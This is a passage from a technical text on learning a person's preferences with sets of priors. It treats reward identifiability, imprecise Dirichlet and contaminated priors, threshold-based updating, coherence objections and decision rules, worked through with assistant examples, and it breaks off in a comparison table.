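Even unlimited, error-free feedback of one kind can leave many reward functions in the set. Benavoli and colleagues pointed out that choices between guaranteed outcomes reveal only a ranking. If the principal ranks coffee above tea and tea above juice, tea could be worth nearly as much as coffee or hardly more than juice.

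This matters when the assistant's actions have uncertain results. Set coffee at 1 and juice at 0, and suppose the assistant can either bring tea or try a machine that produces coffee half the time and juice the other half. It should bring tea if tea is worth more than 0.5, but the ranking doesn't determine whether it is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that choices between gambles determine the value of every course of events except for the zero point and the unit of measurement, neither of which affects what the assistant should do. By varying the machine's chance of producing coffee, a learner with a vacuous prior can halve the range for tea with each error-free answer, as the delivery assistant did for w.

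Skalse and colleagues also find that noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones, because the frequency of Boltzmann-rational mistakes indicates how much better one option is than the other. A builder who uses a single prior may therefore prefer a noisy principal, even though a learner with a vacuous prior would learn nothing from that principal.

Demonstrations of optimal behaviour leave a different gap, because they don't show how the person ranks the remaining options. If a person eats the muffin, the assistant learns that the muffin is best, but not whether cake or soup comes second, which it will need to know if there are no muffins. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, except in problems with one situation and two actions, there are always two reward functions that make the same policies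 optimal but rank the other policies differently.

The most serious gap appears when the learner moves to a new setting. Suppose fetching a parcel is worth 0 to the principal, who instead uses a courier who is late 10% of the time. One reward function gives the courier 0.5 whether or not the parcel is late. Another gives 1.5 for a parcel on time and −8.5 for a late one. Both average 0.5, so both explain the choice. If the courier is late 20% of the time in winter, the first still averages 0.5, but the second averages −0.5, which would mean the principal should fetch the parcels.

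The learner would be unsafe even if the weather changed less. A reward of 10.5 for a parcel on time and −89.5 for a late one also averages 0.5 at first, and it falls to −0.5 when the late rate rises to just 11%. Skalse and Abate prove more generally, for the standard behaviour models, that if the odds of what follows an action change in even one situation, the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour can be as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. The result relies on rewards that depend on what happens after an action, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this about their own version, but people usually do care whether a parcel arrives. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing ways of picking a policy when several reward functions still fit into best-case, worst-case and average-case methods.

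Feedback from a different environment can rule out reward functions that more feedback from the old one can't. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments. If the principal uses the courier when 10% of parcels are late and fetches them when 20% are, every reward function that fits both choices favours the courier at any late rate below 10% and fetching at any rate above 20%. These reward functions can favour different options only at rates between 10% and 20%.

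## Narrowing the set of priors just enough to learn

Ruling out reward functions works only if the builder can guarantee that the principal never makes certain mistakes. Otherwise, the builder can keep the standard update and shrink the set of priors. In *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference*, Bickis describes the target as a set of priors that is nearly vacuous at first but small enough that learning is possible, and calls finding such a set the problematic step. Which priors must be excluded depends on whether the learner observes the principal's preferences directly or only through noisy reports.

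### Limiting how stubborn a prior can be

The imprecise Dirichlet model is the best-known set of this kind. Suppose the principal chooses between A and B many times, picking A each time with an unknown chance θ, and the learner sees every preference without error. Each prior in the model is a beta distribution over θ with two settings. Its mean t is the probability it gives A before any choices, and its strength s is the number of observations it counts for. After a choices of A out of n, such a prior gives A a probability of (a + st)/(n + s) next time. The model fixes s and lets t take any value between 0 and 1, so the probability of A ranges over

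$$\frac{a}{n+s} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{a+s}{n+s}$$

With s = 2 and eight choices of A out of ten, the range is 8/12 to 10/12, or about 0.67 to 0.83. The lower end is the share of choices for A after adding two imaginary choices of B to the ten real ones, and the upper end is the share after adding two of A instead. With n real choices, the width of the range is s/(n + s), which falls from 1 before any choices to about 0.02 after a hundred.

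Peter Walley presented the imprecise Dirichlet model in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, using a bag of marbles whose colours nobody knows in advance. He wanted conclusions that don't depend on how the learner lists the possible outcomes. After eight A's out of ten, a flat prior over θ gives A a probability of 9/12, but only 9/13 if the builder splits B into red B and blue B. Walley's model gives a range of 8/12 to 10/12 either way. It also helps with options the builder forgot. A drinks assistant can keep an entry for "something else", which has an upper probability of 2/12 after ten orders for listed drinks. When someone orders decaf, the builder can give it its own entry without changing the ranges for the other drinks, although the software must first recognise decaf as new.

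The builder has to choose s. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, describes the two extremes. As s approaches 0, a learner that has seen a single choice of A becomes certain that the principal will always choose A. If the builder puts no upper limit on s, the set includes all distributions and the learner never learns. Bernard also lists four single priors that statisticians have proposed for representing ignorance. For two options, their strengths are 0, 1, 1 and 2. After eight A's in ten choices, they give A probabilities between 0.75 and 0.8, all within the range for s = 2. This argument for s = 2 is weaker when there are more options. With ten options, the flat prior has strength 10 and gives A a probability of 0.45, far below that range.

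Most users set s to 2, a convention that *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) calls controversial. In its engineering example, s = 2 makes the learner draw conclusions too quickly about kinds of failure that haven't happened yet. The same could happen with preferences. Suppose there is good evidence that the principal picks A 30% of the time, and the principal then picks B five times in a row. A prior with strength s = 2 lowers the estimated probability of A from 0.3 to 0.09, even though someone who picks A 30% of the time would produce such a run about one time in six.

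A builder with some evidence can limit t and let s vary. If t runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and s from 1 to 10, five A's in ten choices give a range of 0.40 to 0.55, while eight give 0.55 to 0.78. The second range is wider because the choices conflict with the builder's evidence, so the width can serve as a warning of such a conflict.

Bradley reaches the same model from a different direction. What he calls a *learning prior* takes a weighted average of an initial guess γ and the observed share of A's, h/n:

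$$P(\text{A next}) = \frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}\,\gamma + \frac{n}{n+\lambda}\cdot\frac{h}{n}$$

A prior with a large λ barely responds to evidence, which is why the range of probabilities from the set of all learning priors doesn't narrow as evidence comes in. Bradley solves this by capping λ and leaving γ free, which gives the range above with the cap in place of s.

In *A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors*, Benavoli and Zaffalon (2011) ask more generally which sets of priors can start out vacuous and still learn, and they set four conditions.

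1. The learner's prior and updated beliefs must be coherent, in the sense that the bets they support fit together.
2. For the quantities the builder claims to know nothing about, the range starts vacuous.
3. That range changes with the first observation, and the range for any other quantity of interest changes after some finite number.
4. As observations accumulate, the influence of the set disappears, and the range approaches the answer from a flat improper prior. In the A/B example, that answer is the observed share of A's.

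For a family of standard statistical models, they prove that the largest set of matching priors that meets these conditions allows any mean but limits both the strength and the product of strength and mean. If the mean must lie between 0 and 1, limiting the strength also limits the product. If the mean is unbounded, the strength has to shrink as the mean moves away from zero.

For example, suppose the principal makes ten statements of how many pounds more A is worth to them than B. The statements have bell-curve errors of variance 1, and they average £3. A prior with strength 0.1 and a mean of £1,000,000 still gives an estimate of about £9,900, and a more distant mean would give a larger one. If the product of strength and mean can't exceed 5 in size and all the strengths are close to zero, the estimates range only from about £2.50 to £3.50.

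### What noise adds

Capping the prior strength is not enough when the principal can misreport a preference. Piatti and colleagues proved that with any positive error rate, the imprecise Dirichlet model keeps its full range of probabilities. Benavoli and Zaffalon add that a set of beta priors can learn from such reports only if every prior mean t stays between some ε and 1 − ε, so the set can no longer be called vacuous.

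The smallest allowed prior mean, t, can be very low without preventing learning. Suppose each report is wrong with probability 0.1, s is 2, and the principal reports A ten times out of ten. If t can't go below 0.01, the lower probability of A next time is 0.81, close to the 0.83 that error-free reports would give. If t can go down to one in a million, the lower probability is still 0.80. But if t can go down to one in ten billion, the chance of ten mistakes in a row, the lower probability drops below 0.01.

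The pounds example is different because the quantity has no upper or lower limit. Benavoli and Zaffalon show that, for such a quantity, a set of bell-curve priors can start vacuous and still learn from imperfect observations. Statements around £3 become almost impossible as the true value moves towards a million pounds, so ordinary error can't explain them even under a prior centred far away. The result assumes well-behaved errors and would fail if they were occasionally wild. If the principal types a random number one time in a hundred, a statement of £3 keeps some minimum probability however large the true value is. Under priors centred far enough away, typing mistakes could then explain all ten statements.

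### A floor under every hypothesis

In the basic A/B case the principal has one fixed preference, so a prior is just a probability for A, and only priors close to 0 or 1 prevent learning. The builder can exclude them by setting a *floor* e, the smallest prior probability that any member of the set may give to either hypothesis. The most doubtful member then starts A at e. If each answer is right with probability q, every net answer for A multiplies that member's odds by q/(1 − q), so after k net answers its odds for A are

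$$\frac{e}{1-e}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{k}$$

For the lower probability of A to reach a target L, these odds must be at least L/(1 − L). Taking logarithms and solving for k gives

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\dfrac{L}{1-L} + \ln\dfrac{1-e}{e}}{\ln\dfrac{q}{1-q}}$$

The table shows how many net answers and how many questions it takes to raise the lower probability of A to 0.9. The number of questions is an average for a principal who prefers A, and it exceeds the number of net answers because each wrong answer cancels a right one.

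| Floor | Net answers, accuracy 0.9 | Questions, accuracy 0.9 | Net answers, accuracy 0.6 | Questions, accuracy 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 5 | 17 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 5 | about 6 | 23 | 115 |
| 0.000001 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 200 |

Making the floor ten times lower requires about one more net answer when answers are careful, so the builder can be very cautious. When answers are careless, it requires between five and six more net answers, or nearly thirty more questions.

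Longer lists require a lower floor on each hypothesis's prior probability, since a thousand hypotheses can't each have a prior above 0.001. But the number of answers needed grows only logarithmically as the floor falls. For the 10^400 possible goals in the Minecraft assistant's world, the formula gives about 420 net answers at an accuracy of 0.9. This assumes that every answer favours the right goal over each of the others by nine to one, which isn't true of answers to ordinary questions. An answer about one block doesn't help the assistant tell which of two houses the principal wants if both have the same block in that place.

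Like a flat prior, a floor depends on how the builder draws up the list. If the builder splits B into red B and blue B, each with a floor of 0.01, the lower bound on B's total probability is 0.02.

### Mixing a base prior with a vacuous part

A *contaminated prior* gives the builder more control over the floors. Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, defines it as the set of all mixtures

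$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P^{*} + \varepsilon\, Q$$

where P\* is a base prior that the builder chooses, Q can be any distribution at all, and ε is the level of contamination. If ℓ(R) is the probability of the answers so far under reward function R, the lower probability of a claim E becomes

$$\underline{P}(E \mid \text{answers}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{R \in E} P^{*}(R)\,\ell(R)}{(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{R} P^{*}(R)\,\ell(R) + \varepsilon \max_{R \notin E} \ell(R)}$$

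The last term represents the least favourable Q, which puts all its weight on whichever rival explains the answers best.

With a 50/50 base, 99% contamination and three answers for A, ℓ is 0.729 for the reward function that favours A and 0.001 for the other. The numerator is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.003645, and the denominator is 0.01 × 0.365 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00464. This gives a lower probability of A of about 0.79, even though 99% of the prior was left unspecified. At 100% contamination the numerator is zero, so the learner learns nothing from the answers.

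In this two-option case, 99% contamination is the same as a floor of 0.005, because each hypothesis keeps at least 1% of its base probability. In general, the floor for each reward function is (1 − ε) times its base probability. Splitting B into red and blue also splits its base probability, so B's total floor stays the same.

The builder can choose the base using whatever evidence they have. If a café's sales are 60% coffee, 30% tea and 10% juice, 90% contamination gives these drinks floors of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. If the learner asks whether a particular drink is the guest's favourite, and answers are 90% accurate, it needs three net "yes" answers to reach a lower probability of 0.9 for coffee or tea, and only one more for juice, the least popular drink. But a drink that the base leaves out has a floor of zero, so the learner can never become confident that it is the favourite.

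Contaminated priors also work for repeated choices, with no separate cap on strength. With a flat base over θ and 50% contamination, the lower probability that the principal picks A more often than B is 0.65 after eight error-free choices of A out of ten, and above 0.999999 after eighty out of a hundred. The set still contains very stubborn priors, but the base makes up half of each one, and the evidence shifts weight to that half.

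Martin reports a 2002 theorem of Walley's that gives a reason to choose a particular ε. The builder picks a limit ᾱ and sets ε to at least 1/(2 − ᾱ). Then, for every α up to ᾱ, the chance that the learner gives a true claim an upper probability of α or less is at most α, whatever the principal prefers. For ᾱ = 0.5, ε = 2/3 is enough. With that ε and a 50/50 base, three answers for A in the A/B case give a lower probability of 0.993.

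This guarantee makes the learner's estimates narrow more slowly than standard statistical methods allow. Walley accepted the slower learning because his conclusions don't depend on the rule for when to stop collecting data, but Martin doesn't think it is justified. Walley's choice looks better for an assistant that keeps asking questions until it is confident. Both the guarantee and the floors assume that the feedback model is right.

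### Whether the choices are arbitrary

The objection that a floor is arbitrary applies equally to the strength, the base prior and the level of contamination, because none of them comes from the evidence. Bradley replies that the cap on λ expresses an attitude to risk, in this case how readily the learner should draw conclusions. He suggests choosing the cap by deciding how high the lower probability should be after a given amount of evidence. For instance, a builder might require ten A's out of ten to give A a lower probability of at least 0.8. Since 10/(10 + λ) must then be at least 0.8, λ can't exceed 2.5. Castro and Hart could answer that 0.8 is arbitrary too, but Bradley thinks we shouldn't expect rationality to determine a single correct level of caution.

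A learner can learn from noisy answers only if its builder makes some commitment of this kind, but the exact value of s often matters little once there is enough feedback. After eight A's out of ten, raising s from 2 to 4 widens the range from 0.67–0.83 to 0.57–0.86. After eighty out of a hundred, it widens the range only from 0.78–0.80 to 0.77–0.81. The base prior is harder to defend on a long list of goals, because it can make one goal's floor billions of times lower than another's. For example, a base prior built from a collection of houses might give a maze a floor that low, even though some users want one.

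### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models already use something like a set of reward functions. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. The first trains 20 small networks, called heads, on top of one frozen language model. The second trains 8 lightweight modifications of the whole model, and the third scores each response 20 times with different parts of the network randomly switched off. In these three methods, the reward is the average score and the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the scores. The fourth puts a bell-curve prior on the weights of a single head and calculates the uncertainty from the updated distribution.

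Each method then sets bounds around the reward, for example two standard deviations on either side for the 20 heads, or half a standard deviation for the single head with a prior. It calculates the highest probability that annotators prefer response A to response B from A's upper bound and B's lower bound, and the lowest probability from A's lower bound and B's upper bound. If A's reward is 1.0 ± 0.3 and B's is 0.2 ± 0.3, the gap is between 0.2 and 1.4, and the logistic model gives a probability between 0.55 and 0.80.

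The study trained these models on three sets of comparisons, containing about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 examples, and tested them on a separate benchmark. Predicted probabilities were typically off by less than 0.10, and observed frequencies fell outside the bounds by less than 0.04 on average. No method was best everywhere, and the choice of starting model made more difference than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. The gains got smaller as models grew, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

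The error measure for the bounds counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside them, so a learner with a vacuous prior, whose bounds are always 0 and 1, would get a perfect score. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks models by how often they are confident and right, with a penalty for confident errors.

These bounds depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. Twenty heads on one frozen language model can differ only in how they use the features that the model represents, so if it encodes two responses identically, each head gives both the same reward. The heads differ because they start from different random weights, and an optional training term keeps them close to where they started. Those starting weights act as the prior, although nobody chose them to represent ignorance about people's values. The fourth method gets its bounds from a single prior, not a set. The best results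 came from models that had already learned from millions of other people's comparisons, which gave them a strong prior about what a new user will want.

Another training term keeps the rewards centred on zero. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so one head could score two responses 1 and 0 while another scored them 6 and 5. Both heads would predict the same preference, but without centring, the standard deviation across heads would wrongly indicate high uncertainty. All four methods also use the logistic feedback model and treat disagreement between annotators as random error around one shared reward function.

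The study didn't train a language model against these bounds, so it doesn't show whether they would stop the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward. Good benchmark scores also don't show how the ensemble would handle a user with unusual values. A developer could test this by adding a head that starts with a strong preference for, say, very short answers, and counting how many comparisons it takes to reverse that preference. If the original ensemble narrows its bounds long before then, its confidence depends on not having started with such a head.

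## Changing the update rule so that failed priors drop out

Narrowing the set of priors commits the learner to opinions before it has received any feedback. For example, under every prior in the imprecise Dirichlet model, a principal who kept choosing forever would certainly pick both A and B at some point. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, criticize narrowed sets for this sort of certainty because no evidence supports it. A builder who agrees can keep the vacuous prior and use the principal's answers to determine which of its members to set aside.

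Regular extension drops only the priors that gave the feedback a probability of zero. After three answers for A, it keeps the prior certain of B, even though that prior gave the answers a probability of 0.001 and the prior certain of A gave them 0.729. A stricter update would also drop priors that predicted the feedback badly.

### Judging priors by how well they predicted

The strictest version keeps only the priors that gave the feedback the highest probability, then applies Bayes' rule to them. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defined this rule, which economists call *maximum-likelihood updating*. In the A/B case, a single answer for A leaves only the prior that is certain of A. The learner goes from total ignorance to total certainty after one answer, even though one answer in ten is wrong.

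A threshold makes the rule less hasty. If D is the feedback and M the credal set, the learner keeps the priors

$$\{\, P \in M : P(D) \ge t \cdot \max_{P' \in M} P'(D) \,\}$$

and applies Bayes' rule to each of them. Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, calls this the α-cut rule, and Peden and colleagues also credit a 2001 paper by Wilson. A threshold t of 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating, and as t approaches 0 the rule approaches regular extension.

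A prior that gives A the probability p predicts an answer for A with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, which is at most 0.9. With t = 0.15, a prior survives only if it gives the answer a probability of at least 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, which requires p to be at least 0.044. Bayes' rule raises 0.044 to 0.29, so after one answer for A, the surviving priors' updated probabilities for A range from 0.29 to 1. Three answers for A, tested together, have a probability of 0.001 + 0.728p. A prior then survives only if p is at least 0.149, and the range after updating is 0.992 to 1.

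The table gives the lower probability of A for several thresholds, with a flat prior for comparison.

| Threshold t | After 1 answer for A | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.864 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.929 | 0.992 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.9875 | 0.9986 |
| 0.75 | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.9995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat prior | 0.9 | 0.9878 | 0.9986 |

In the A/B case with a threshold of 0.75, a learner that began with no opinion is more confident after one answer than a learner that began at 50/50. This happens only for thresholds above 0.5. Heyen (2014) found a similar anomaly in bets on urns. A decision-maker who judges every bet by its worst case should avoid an urn of unknown composition, but dropping priors after the fact can make that urn look better than one with known contents.

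As answers for A accumulate, the most doubtful surviving prior approaches p = t. The threshold therefore eventually acts like a floor, except that the learner hears the answers first and then puts the floor under whichever option they favour. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2019) proposes a rule that does this more directly, by moving the whole credal set part of the way towards the priors that predicted best. If the set is vacuous and the move is a tenth of the way, any majority of answers for A puts a floor of 0.1 under A.

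Dropping failed priors also removes the sharp difference between perfect and almost perfect feedback. In one of Cattaneo's examples, the learner has the imprecise Dirichlet model's priors with strength 1, and seven of nine reports are successes. Here a success represents a report that the principal wanted A rather than B. Under the standard update, the lower probability that the principal wants A next time is 0.7 if reports are error-free, but 0 for any positive error rate. If the learner drops failed priors using a threshold of 0.01, the lower probability is about 0.701 for error-free reports, 0.704 for an error rate of 1% and 0.727 for 10%. It rises slightly because some of the reports for B may have been mistakes.

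For repeated choices, the threshold rule narrows its range of probabilities more slowly than the imprecise Dirichlet model. If a principal picks A in eighty of a hundred error-free choices, the threshold rule with a vacuous prior over θ and t = 0.15 puts the probability of A next time between 0.72 and 0.87, while the Dirichlet model with strength 2 puts it between 0.78 and 0.80. Bradley's *Coherence, Learning and Invariance* observes that the threshold rule's range seems to shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving the range takes four times as many observations. The extra caution is reasonable here because a principal who picks A 75% of the time could easily pick it eighty times in a hundred, and the Dirichlet model's range excludes 0.75.

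### One answer at a time or all together

After three answers for A, the lower probability was 0.992 because the learner tested its priors on all three at once. If it applies the threshold after each answer instead, the lower probability is only 0.971, because priors between 0.044 and 0.149 pass each separate test but fail the joint one. The first answer removes the priors below 0.044, and Bayes' rule raises the lowest remaining one to 0.29. The next two answers remove nothing, because a member at 0.29 gives another answer for A a probability of 0.33, well above the required 0.135. Bayes' rule then raises the lower probability from 0.29 to 0.79 and then to 0.971.

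The order of the answers also matters. Two answers for A followed by one for B give a range of 0.29 to 1, but if the answer for B comes first, the range is 0.26 to 0.995. The effect is much larger under maximum-likelihood updating, where the first answer leaves a single prior with no uncertainty and no later answer can change it. If the principal's first answer is a mistake, the learner can never correct it.

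Peden and colleagues describe another failure, which they call *local inertia*. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and the learner has a vacuous prior and a threshold of 0.75. After the first toss, its range for the probability of heads is 0.75 to 1, and after 200 heads the range is still 0.75 to 1. This happens when the learner tests its priors on one toss at a time, because a prior that keeps the probability of heads at 0.75 whatever the earlier results passes every test. But that prior gives the whole run a probability of only about 10⁻²⁵, so it fails if the learner tests it on the whole run. The lower probability of heads then rises to the 200th root of 0.75, about 0.9986. Local inertia is therefore a decisive objection to testing one toss at a time, but not to the threshold itself.

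Epstein and Schneider's version of the rule, in *Learning Under Ambiguity* (2007), fixes this by having the learner go back to its original set of priors after each new observation and test every one on the whole history. A prior that failed earlier can return if later evidence favours it. Two answers for A and one for B then give a range of 0.29 to 1, whatever order they arrive in.

The learner doesn't have to store the history to do this. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) keeps every prior and weights it by how well it has predicted so far compared with the best one. After three answers for A, the prior certain of B has a weight of 1/729. The paper proves that the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. Cattaneo recommends a similar repair. The weights make sense only if the same process produces all the observations. If the principal's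 tastes change from week to week, a prior that predicted them badly before may describe them well later.

Epstein and Schneider also apply the test to the feedback model. Their learner judges theories that each combine a prior with a guess about how every past observation came about. In one example, an urn contains five balls. A coin toss fixes the colour of one ball permanently, while a stranger replaces the other four before each draw, always including at least one black and one white. After five draws, three of them black, a learner with a threshold of 0.1 puts the chance that the permanent ball is black between 0.4 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.001, the range is wider after twenty draws than after five, even though the share of black draws is the same, because a longer record allows more explanations of how the stranger replaced the other balls. The permanent ball is like the principal's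 preference, and the other four are like their mood and attention. A learner that is unsure about both can become less confident as answers come in. The A/B case doesn't show this because it fixes the accuracy at 0.9.

### Ranking reward functions by error rate

A learner that keeps a score for each prior could instead score the reward functions and do without priors. The statistician Ryan Martin calls a method that turns data into upper and lower probabilities an *inferential model*. One construction starts from the relative likelihood of each hypothesis, which is its likelihood divided by that of the best hypothesis. It then asks how often the hypothesis, if true, would score that badly:

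$$\text{plausibility of } H \text{ given } y = P_H\big(\text{relative likelihood of } H \text{ given } Y \;\le\; \text{relative likelihood of } H \text{ given } y\big)$$

Here y is the feedback received and Y is the feedback that might have arrived if H were true. After three answers for A, the relative likelihood of "the principal prefers B" is 1/729. If the principal does prefer B, a relative likelihood that low occurs only when all three answers are wrong, which has a probability of 0.001. B's plausibility, which serves as its upper probability, is therefore 0.001, and A's lower probability is 0.999.

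For every level α, this method gives the true hypothesis a plausibility of α or less with probability at most α. Martin calls this property *validity*. Walley's guarantee for contaminated priors held only up to a chosen level. If the builder's assistants act against a preference only when its plausibility is 0.05 or less, each assistant has at most a 5% chance of wrongly dismissing what its principal wants. Validity alone is easy to achieve. The standard update with a vacuous prior is valid because it always gives every hypothesis an upper probability of 1.

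The guarantee covers the method's performance over many uses, so 0.001 is not the probability that this principal prefers B. Suppose only one person in ten thousand prefers A. Among people who give three answers for A, about 93% actually prefer B and made three mistakes. The method rates B at 0.001 for all of them. The guarantee still holds, because only one in a thousand people who prefer B answers this way. A builder who knows how rare the preference for A is should use that knowledge, but this version of the method has no way to include it.

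The plausibility also depends on answers the principal never gave. Walley (2002) divides theories of inference into those that depend only on the likelihood of the actual observations and those that offer guarantees over repeated samples. Inferential models of this kind are in the second group. Suppose the principal answers A, B, A, A. If the learner had planned to ask four questions, B has a plausibility of 0.0037. If it had planned to stop when one option led by two, the same answers give B a plausibility of 0.012. An assistant must therefore fix its stopping rule in advance, rather than decide as it goes whether to ask again, or give up the guarantee. The threshold rule, applied to the whole history, gives the same range under both plans.

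### The coherence objection

The threshold rule breaks Walley's *coherence*, because the bets a learner accepts before and after the evidence may be inconsistent with each other. Bradley gives an example he credits to Cattaneo. A fair coin selects one of two lotteries, each with 100 tickets. Heads selects a lottery that the learner knows is fair, and tails selects one it knows nothing about. Before the draw, the learner gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5, so it will pay £0.49 for a bet that returns £1 on heads.

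Someone then announces the winning ticket, say 37. Under the prior that predicted this best, the unknown lottery always draws 37. With t = 0.15, every surviving prior gives 37 a chance of at least 0.14 in the unknown lottery, compared with 0.01 in the fair one. The learner now gives tails a probability of at least 0.93 and will pay £0.93 for a bet that returns £1 on tails. It has spent £1.42 on two bets that together return exactly £1. The same would have happened with any other number.

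The standard update avoids the loss, but whichever ticket wins, it widens the probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.01 to 1. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) show that the rival updates for sets of priors often lead to incompatible conclusions, and that each can behave in strange ways that Bayes' rule with a single prior cannot. A builder who gives up the single prior therefore has to choose which of these problems to accept.

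Cattaneo concedes the point about coherence but explains that any update rule that learns from a vacuous prior, including an inferential model, must violate Walley's requirement. *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* accepts a weaker form of coherence to make learning possible. The size of the loss also depends on the threshold. In the lottery, any t below 0.01 avoids the loss, and Bradley guesses, without a proof, that some small enough threshold always will when the possibilities are finite. But with a threshold that small, the lower probability of A in the A/B case wouldn't move until there were three matching answers.

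An assistant could lose in this way without a bookmaker, by spending money to prepare for one outcome and then, whatever it learned, spending more to switch to the other. The risk is greatest when the assistant has a precise probability for one thing, like the coin, and no precise probability for another, like the second lottery.

### Plans that the learner abandons

Suppose the A/B learner can also leave the choice to the principal, which is worth 0.5 because of the trouble it causes. The learner judges each plan by its worst expected value. Before it asks its one question, the plan of handing over whatever the principal names is worth 0.9 whichever option they prefer, so the learner adopts it. After the principal names A, the lower probability of A is 0.29 at t = 0.15. Handing over A then has a worst expected value of 0.29, so the learner leaves the choice to the principal instead. It would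 have done the same if the principal had named B, so asking was pointless even though the original plan was good.

This objection applies more strongly to the standard update. Under that update, the worst-case value of A stays at 0 after any number of answers, so the learner never carries out the plan, whereas the threshold learner does so after two matching answers. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) restores consistency by applying Bayes' rule to a subset of the priors chosen to protect the plan. Keeping only the priors that give A at least 0.1 would work here, because A is then worth at least 0.5 after the answer. However, the subset depends on the decision, so two assistants with the same prior and the same feedback could reach different beliefs about a principal if one had a better fallback option.

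### Choosing the threshold and surviving bad luck

The threshold, like a floor, doesn't come from the evidence, but statistical practice offers some guidance. Epstein and Schneider point out that if each prior in the set is certain of one value of an unknown quantity, the rule amounts to a likelihood-ratio test, and in large samples a t of about 0.15 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. *In all LikelihoodS* (2023), which applies the rule to classifiers that learn from labels they have assigned themselves, suggests keeping more priors when one trusts the data less. By that advice, a builder who doubts the 0.9 in the feedback model would lower t.

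The A/B case also suggests an upper limit on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 or less and applies to the whole history, Martin's guarantee holds whatever stopping rule the learner uses. With a threshold of 0.75, a single wrong answer gives the true preference an upper probability of 0.04, and this happens to one principal in ten.

Bad luck can still remove the right prior. If a principal prefers A and answers with 90% accuracy, there is a one-in-nine chance that B will have more answers than A at some point. At t = 0.15, the prior certain of A then fails the test. The damage is limited if the set is vacuous, because priors that merely lean towards A or B survive, and a deficit of one answer leaves A with an upper probability of 0.71. The damage is worse if the builder includes only the two priors that are certain. The range for A still begins at 0 to 1, but a deficit of one answer rules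 out A entirely.

Re-evaluation is the main defence, since the deleted prior returns as soon as the answers are evenly split again. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* reports that Epstein and Schneider's learner eventually finds the truth when all the draws come from one unchanging urn. This offers some reassurance if the assistant can keep asking questions, but not if it must act irreversibly after two answers.

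Some philosophers object to the whole approach because they think beliefs should depend only on evidence, and dropping priors looks like a way to escape belief inertia. William Peden's *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* warns people who hold this view against such ad hoc repairs and calls for an update rule with independent support. It argues that Kyburg's rules have that support because they give sensible results in ordinary cases. For example, someone who knows that at least 90% of swans are white, but that at most 5% of Australian swans are, should use the second figure for an Australian swan, whether or not inertia is a problem.

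Cattaneo replies to this kind of worry that a prior which gave the evidence almost no probability is almost refuted. A Bayesian with a probability distribution over priors would give it very little weight, and nobody would call that ad hoc. Kyburg's method also has a threshold, the probability at which the learner accepts a statement as part of its evidence, and Peden allows that context may set it. So the case for Kyburg's method can't be that it avoids choosing a threshold. Peden's more general defence, that any workable theory has to allow some conclusions the evidence doesn't prove, supports the threshold rule for priors just as well.

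## Deciding when the evidence leaves the choice open

After any of these updates, some members of the credal set may still favour one action while others favour another, so the learner needs a rule for choosing. Suppose an assistant can move the principal's lunchtime meeting to the morning. The move's value to the principal could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Under a vacuous prior, the expected value of the move also ranges from −1 to 1.

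*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for such cases, three of which can permit more than one option.

- *Interval dominance* rejects an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. The range for the move includes 0, so the rule permits both options.
- *Maximality* rejects an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected value under every member of the set. Some members expect the move to help and others expect it to harm, so both options survive.
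- *E-admissibility* permits every option that is best under at least one member. The member certain that the move is worth 1 favours moving, and the member certain that it is worth −1 favours doing nothing.

Other rules usually pick one option. Maximin picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value, which is −1 for moving the meeting and 0 for doing nothing, so the assistant does nothing. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. Moving the meeting falls short by 1 if the move is worth −1, and doing nothing falls short by 1 if the move is worth 1, so the two tie. Tossing a fair coin between them gives half the value of the move on average, which falls short by only 0.5 at either extreme, so the rule selects the coin toss.

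If the value of the move runs from −L to U, the best probability of moving and the largest expected shortfall that remains are

$$p = \frac{U}{L+U} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{LU}{L+U}$$

The table shows what the rules recommend as the range narrows.

| Expected value of the move | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility | Maximin | Minimax regret without a coin | Minimax regret with a weighted coin |
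|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | Either | Do nothing | Either (1 each) | Move with probability 0.5 |
| −0.2 to 1 | Either | Do nothing | Move (0.2 against 1) | Move with probability 0.83 |
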